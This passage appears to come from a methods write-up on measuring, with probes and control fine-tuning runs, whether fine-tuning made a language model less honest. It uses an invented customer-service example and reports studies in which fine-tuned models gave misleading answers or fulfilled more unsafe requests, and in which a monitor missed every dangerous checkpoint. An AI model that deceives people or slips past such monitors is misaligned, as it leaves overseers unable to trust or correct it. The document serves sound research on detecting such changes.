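Under the first assumption, putting benign examples in the original model's prompt can't replace training a control on them. Gröger and colleagues found that examples in a prompt also produce a shared shift, but it is nearly perpendicular to the one from LoRA. The two methods also change behaviour differently. Hunter and colleagues compared their effects on untargeted traits and found a correlation of only 0.16 in the chat model Qwen3.5-9B, though it was 0.67 in its base model.

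Additivity is harder to check. Across 237 runs that used prompting or training, Hunter and colleagues found that untargeted traits typically changed about a quarter as much as the targeted one, and tended to change more when the targeted trait changed more (a correlation of 0.45). If strongly worded completions also cause more generic drift than bland ones, the subtraction includes the extra drift in the targeted change, because it measures everything that changes when the developer swaps one set of completions for the other.

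A shift in the probe's zero point doesn't affect the estimate if it is equal in both models, but it can make a fixed threshold unreliable. In the matched experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, the ridge-regression version of their monitor ranked Mistral's checkpoints perfectly but flagged all 45 safe ones. For Qwen, it had an AUC of 0.993 but missed all eight dangerous checkpoints. Comparing each checkpoint with known safe ones would have worked much better in both cases. But re-centring each model on the same prompts before subtracting would make the estimate zero, whatever the training had done.

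### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, which replace the earlier ones for the customer-service company. The company trains three models on its transcripts and three on candid answers to the same customer messages. The models within each group differ only in their seed.

| | Honesty readings | Mean | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Transcripts (target runs) | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
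| Candid answers (benign runs) | 1.3, 1.4, 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

The raw change is −1.2. Of this, −0.6 is generic, because the benign runs show it too, and the remaining −0.6 is targeted.

Each group has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{3} + \frac{0.1^2}{3}} = 0.082$$

Six runs minus two estimated means leaves four degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The estimated targeted change is −0.6, with an interval from −0.83 to −0.37. It makes up an estimated 50% of the raw change, but the data are consistent with anything from about 35% to 65%.

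This interval assumes that readings vary between runs in a roughly normal way, which six runs are too few to confirm. A permutation test doesn't need that assumption. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, and only two of them, the actual grouping and its reverse, separate the readings completely. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs per group. With four runs per group the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03, so a fourth run in each group is worth adding.

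The company might also pair runs that share a seed and analyse the differences within pairs. With so few pairs, the width of the interval depends heavily on which runs share a seed. If 0.7 pairs with 1.3, 0.8 with 1.4 and 0.9 with 1.5, every difference is −0.6 and the interval has zero width. If 0.7 instead pairs with 1.5 and 0.9 with 1.3, the interval is ±0.50. The company should choose the method before it sees the readings.

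### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

Each reading in the example is an average over many prompts, so it may seem that one run per group would do. But the scatter has two sources. If readings vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_{run}$ between runs and $\sigma_{prompt}$ between prompts within a run, the mean of $k$ runs on $n$ prompts has a variance of

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\sigma_{run}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{prompt}^2}{n}\right)$$

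Adding prompts shrinks only the second term. Suppose $\sigma_{prompt}$ is 0.5 and the company uses 1,000 prompts. If it treats the prompts as its sample, the margin of error for the difference between any two runs is ±0.04. It would find a highly significant difference between the benign runs at 1.3 and 1.5, which differ only in their seed. A company with one run per group might get −0.4 ± 0.04 (0.9 against 1.3) or −0.8 ± 0.04 (0.7 against 1.5), and both intervals exclude −0.6.

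Some such difference will almost always exist, since a probe can distinguish nearly any two adapters, as Zolfaghari found. It can also be large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on two general instruction datasets, with five seeds per combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled. In the combination with the widest gap, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. If we treat the 440 requests as a sample, this gap is more than three standard errors, although picking the highest and lowest of five runs exaggerates it.

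The variation isn't always symmetric, either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model with different seeds. Two scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7, which the paper interprets as an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter. If one run in three fails like this, a group of three has a 30% chance of containing no failures, and its interval will then be much too narrow. In the same three runs, the share of the model's reasoning that was in Greek didn't vary at all. Because variation can differ this much between scores, the company has to measure it directly in its honesty readings rather than estimate it from another score.

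Even careful studies can overstate their precision. Nghiem and colleagues report that LLaMA gave misaligned answers 22.2% of the time after training on reckless stories, with a 95% interval of 19.4% to 24.3%. They resampled three seeds, and the interval runs from the lowest of the three results to the highest. The usual formula for three observations gives a wider interval, about 16% to 28%. They also report a p-value below $10^{-15}$ for the difference from the safe runs, but their test treats individual answers, rather than runs, as the sample. The difference is still convincing because all three safe runs scored zero.

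### Is the change particular to honesty?

Subtracting the average activation of the benign models from that of the target models gives a vector, and the targeted change of −0.6 is its projection onto the honesty direction. Suppose this vector is 6 units long in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Its projection onto a random direction would typically be about $6/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.09, so the honesty reading has changed more than six times as much as a reading along a random direction typically would.

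That test is easy to pass, and passing it doesn't establish what the movement means. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes models with a steering direction built into their weights. Later fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along that direction as along 1,000 random ones. But most of this change was unrelated to the original edit, and hardly any of it reversed the edit.

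Directions for unrelated traits give a harder test. Suppose the company also takes readings for formality, humour and verbosity. The formality and humour readings differ by less than 0.2 between the groups, but the verbosity reading differs by −1.0, and the verbosity direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the honesty direction. A move of −1.0 along verbosity alone would lower the honesty reading by 0.2, so the company still has to explain the remaining −0.4 of the change in honesty.

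The likely cause is that the agents wrote shorter answers than the candid ones. The company could have caught this before training by testing whether answer length alone distinguishes the two sets. When Zolfaghari ran this kind of check on correct and incorrect answers, length gave an AUC of 0.49 to 0.52, which is chance level. If length does distinguish the company's two sets, it should match their lengths and retrain the controls. Suppose it does so and the targeted change stays at −0.6, which means length wasn't responsible.

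### Checking the probe and the behaviour

The company now tests the frozen probe on labelled honest and dishonest examples in every model, and fits a new probe on part of the same set. It also asks each model a fixed set of questions that it could answer misleadingly. The table gives invented averages for each group.

| | Original model | Benign runs | Target runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe's AUC | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
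| Refitted probe's AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Gap between honest and dishonest examples | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Misleading answers | 4% | 5% | 15% |

The frozen probe still separates the classes in both groups, and refitting gains only 0.01, so rotation has degraded it little. A targeted change of −0.6 is about a tenth of the gap between honest and dishonest examples, which is noticeable but far short of a move from one class to the other.

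If the three target runs gave misleading answers 13%, 15% and 17% of the time and the benign runs 4%, 5% and 6%, the average difference is 10 points, give or take about 4. The content of the transcripts has therefore made the model less honest. The benign models were hardly more misleading than the original, so the generic half of the fall in the reading is not matched by a visible change in behaviour. Only an intervention on the activations can show whether the targeted half causes the misleading answers or merely accompanies them.

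### What different patterns support

Other combinations of results lead to other conclusions. "Holds" in the table means the frozen probe's AUC in both adapted models stays close to its original value.

| Target run's reading | Benign control's reading | Frozen probe's AUC | Behaviour of the target run | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Holds | Less honest than the control | The content made the model less honest |
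| Falls | Falls half as far | Holds | Less honest than the control | The content made the model less honest, but half the fall is generic |
| Falls | Falls as far | Holds | As honest as the original and the control | Generic drift, with no sign of a trait change |
| Falls | Falls as far | Holds | Less honest than the original, like the control | A real change that any similar training would cause, unless the control shares the suspect content |
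| Steady | Rises | Holds | Less honest than the control | Generic drift hides a targeted fall |
| Falls | Steady | Holds | As honest as the control | Ambiguous: a harmless difference in content, or a trait change that the behavioural test missed |
| Steady | Steady | Holds | Less honest than the control | Ambiguous: a trait change that the probe doesn't read, or a loss of ability |
| Falls | Steady | Drops in the target run | As honest as the control | Ambiguous until a refitted probe shows whether the direction has rotated |
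| Falls | Steady | Drops in the target run | Less honest than the control | The behaviour establishes the change, and the reading adds little |

When the reading falls but behaviour doesn't change, the company should first work out how small a change its behavioural test could detect. With 200 questions, a rise from 4% to 6% means 12 misleading answers instead of 8, and each count typically varies by about three by chance, so the test could easily miss the rise. More questions would help, especially ones that resemble the complaints in the transcripts, since those are most likely to reveal a learned habit of evasion. If a larger test still finds no change in behaviour, the probe is probably responding to something else in the completions, such as legal wording.

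A model's behaviour can also get worse while the reading stays steady, because the model can change without moving along the direction being measured. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, fine-tuning often restored the behaviour that the steering edit had suppressed or altered, yet it undid only 0.4% of the edit on average and never more than 2%. Those figures are for weights, but the same could happen with activations. The company should also give the model a knowledge test, because a model that has become less capable can give false answers even if its honesty hasn't changed.

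### A control that was trained less

The table shows how a mistake with the control would change the company's estimate if the true effects were those of the worked example, −0.6 generic and −0.6 targeted.

| Control | Control's reading | Estimated targeted change |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Has only half the generic drift | 1.7 | −0.9 |
| Contains a third of the target's effect | 1.2 | −0.4 |

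A control with half the generic drift makes the targeted change look 50% larger than it is. The usual interval does not account for this error. With the same scatter between runs, it would extend from −1.13 to −0.67 and exclude the true value.

Such a shortfall can occur even with the same recipe and number of examples. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in their two datasets and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The model ended up much less harmful than when trained on the original answers, and after one pass through one dataset it was slightly safer than before any fine-tuning. They conclude that the damage depends on how new the content is to the model. A company that lets the model write its own candid answers could therefore end up with a control that hardly changes. Before training, the company can check that the original model assigns similar average probabilities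 to the two sets of completions.

Training one control for twice as long tests whether an imperfect match in dose matters. If the control's reading moves only from 1.4 to 1.3, the mismatch can't matter much. If it falls to 0.8, generic drift from extra training could account for the whole difference between the groups. Training the control until its activations have drifted as far as the target's would overcorrect. The target's drift includes the targeted change, so a control that drifted equally far would have had too much generic training.

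### A control that shares the effect

If the control's supposedly candid answers are a little evasive, its reading falls for the same reason as the target's. In the last row of the table, this shared content lowers the control's reading by 0.2, and subtracting the control's change removes that 0.2 from the estimate. If the control's answers were exceptionally candid and raised its reading by 0.2, the estimate would be −0.8.

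Comparing the control's behaviour with the original model's helps detect both problems but can't identify their cause. If the benign models mislead customers 9% of the time instead of the original's 4%, the candid answers may contain some evasion, or fine-tuning on any customer-service text may have this effect. A second control, trained on carefully checked answers from another source, can help distinguish these explanations. If it misleads customers only 4% of the time, the first set of answers probably caused the increase.

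If every reasonable control shows the same loss of honesty as the fine-tuned model, subtracting the control removes that loss from the result, but the model has still become less honest. Fraser and colleagues trained two models on two datasets that contained no safety-related questions, and each dataset made both models fulfil substantially more unsafe requests. A developer who used one of these runs as the control for a suspect dataset could find a targeted change of zero and still have a model that is much less safe than the original.
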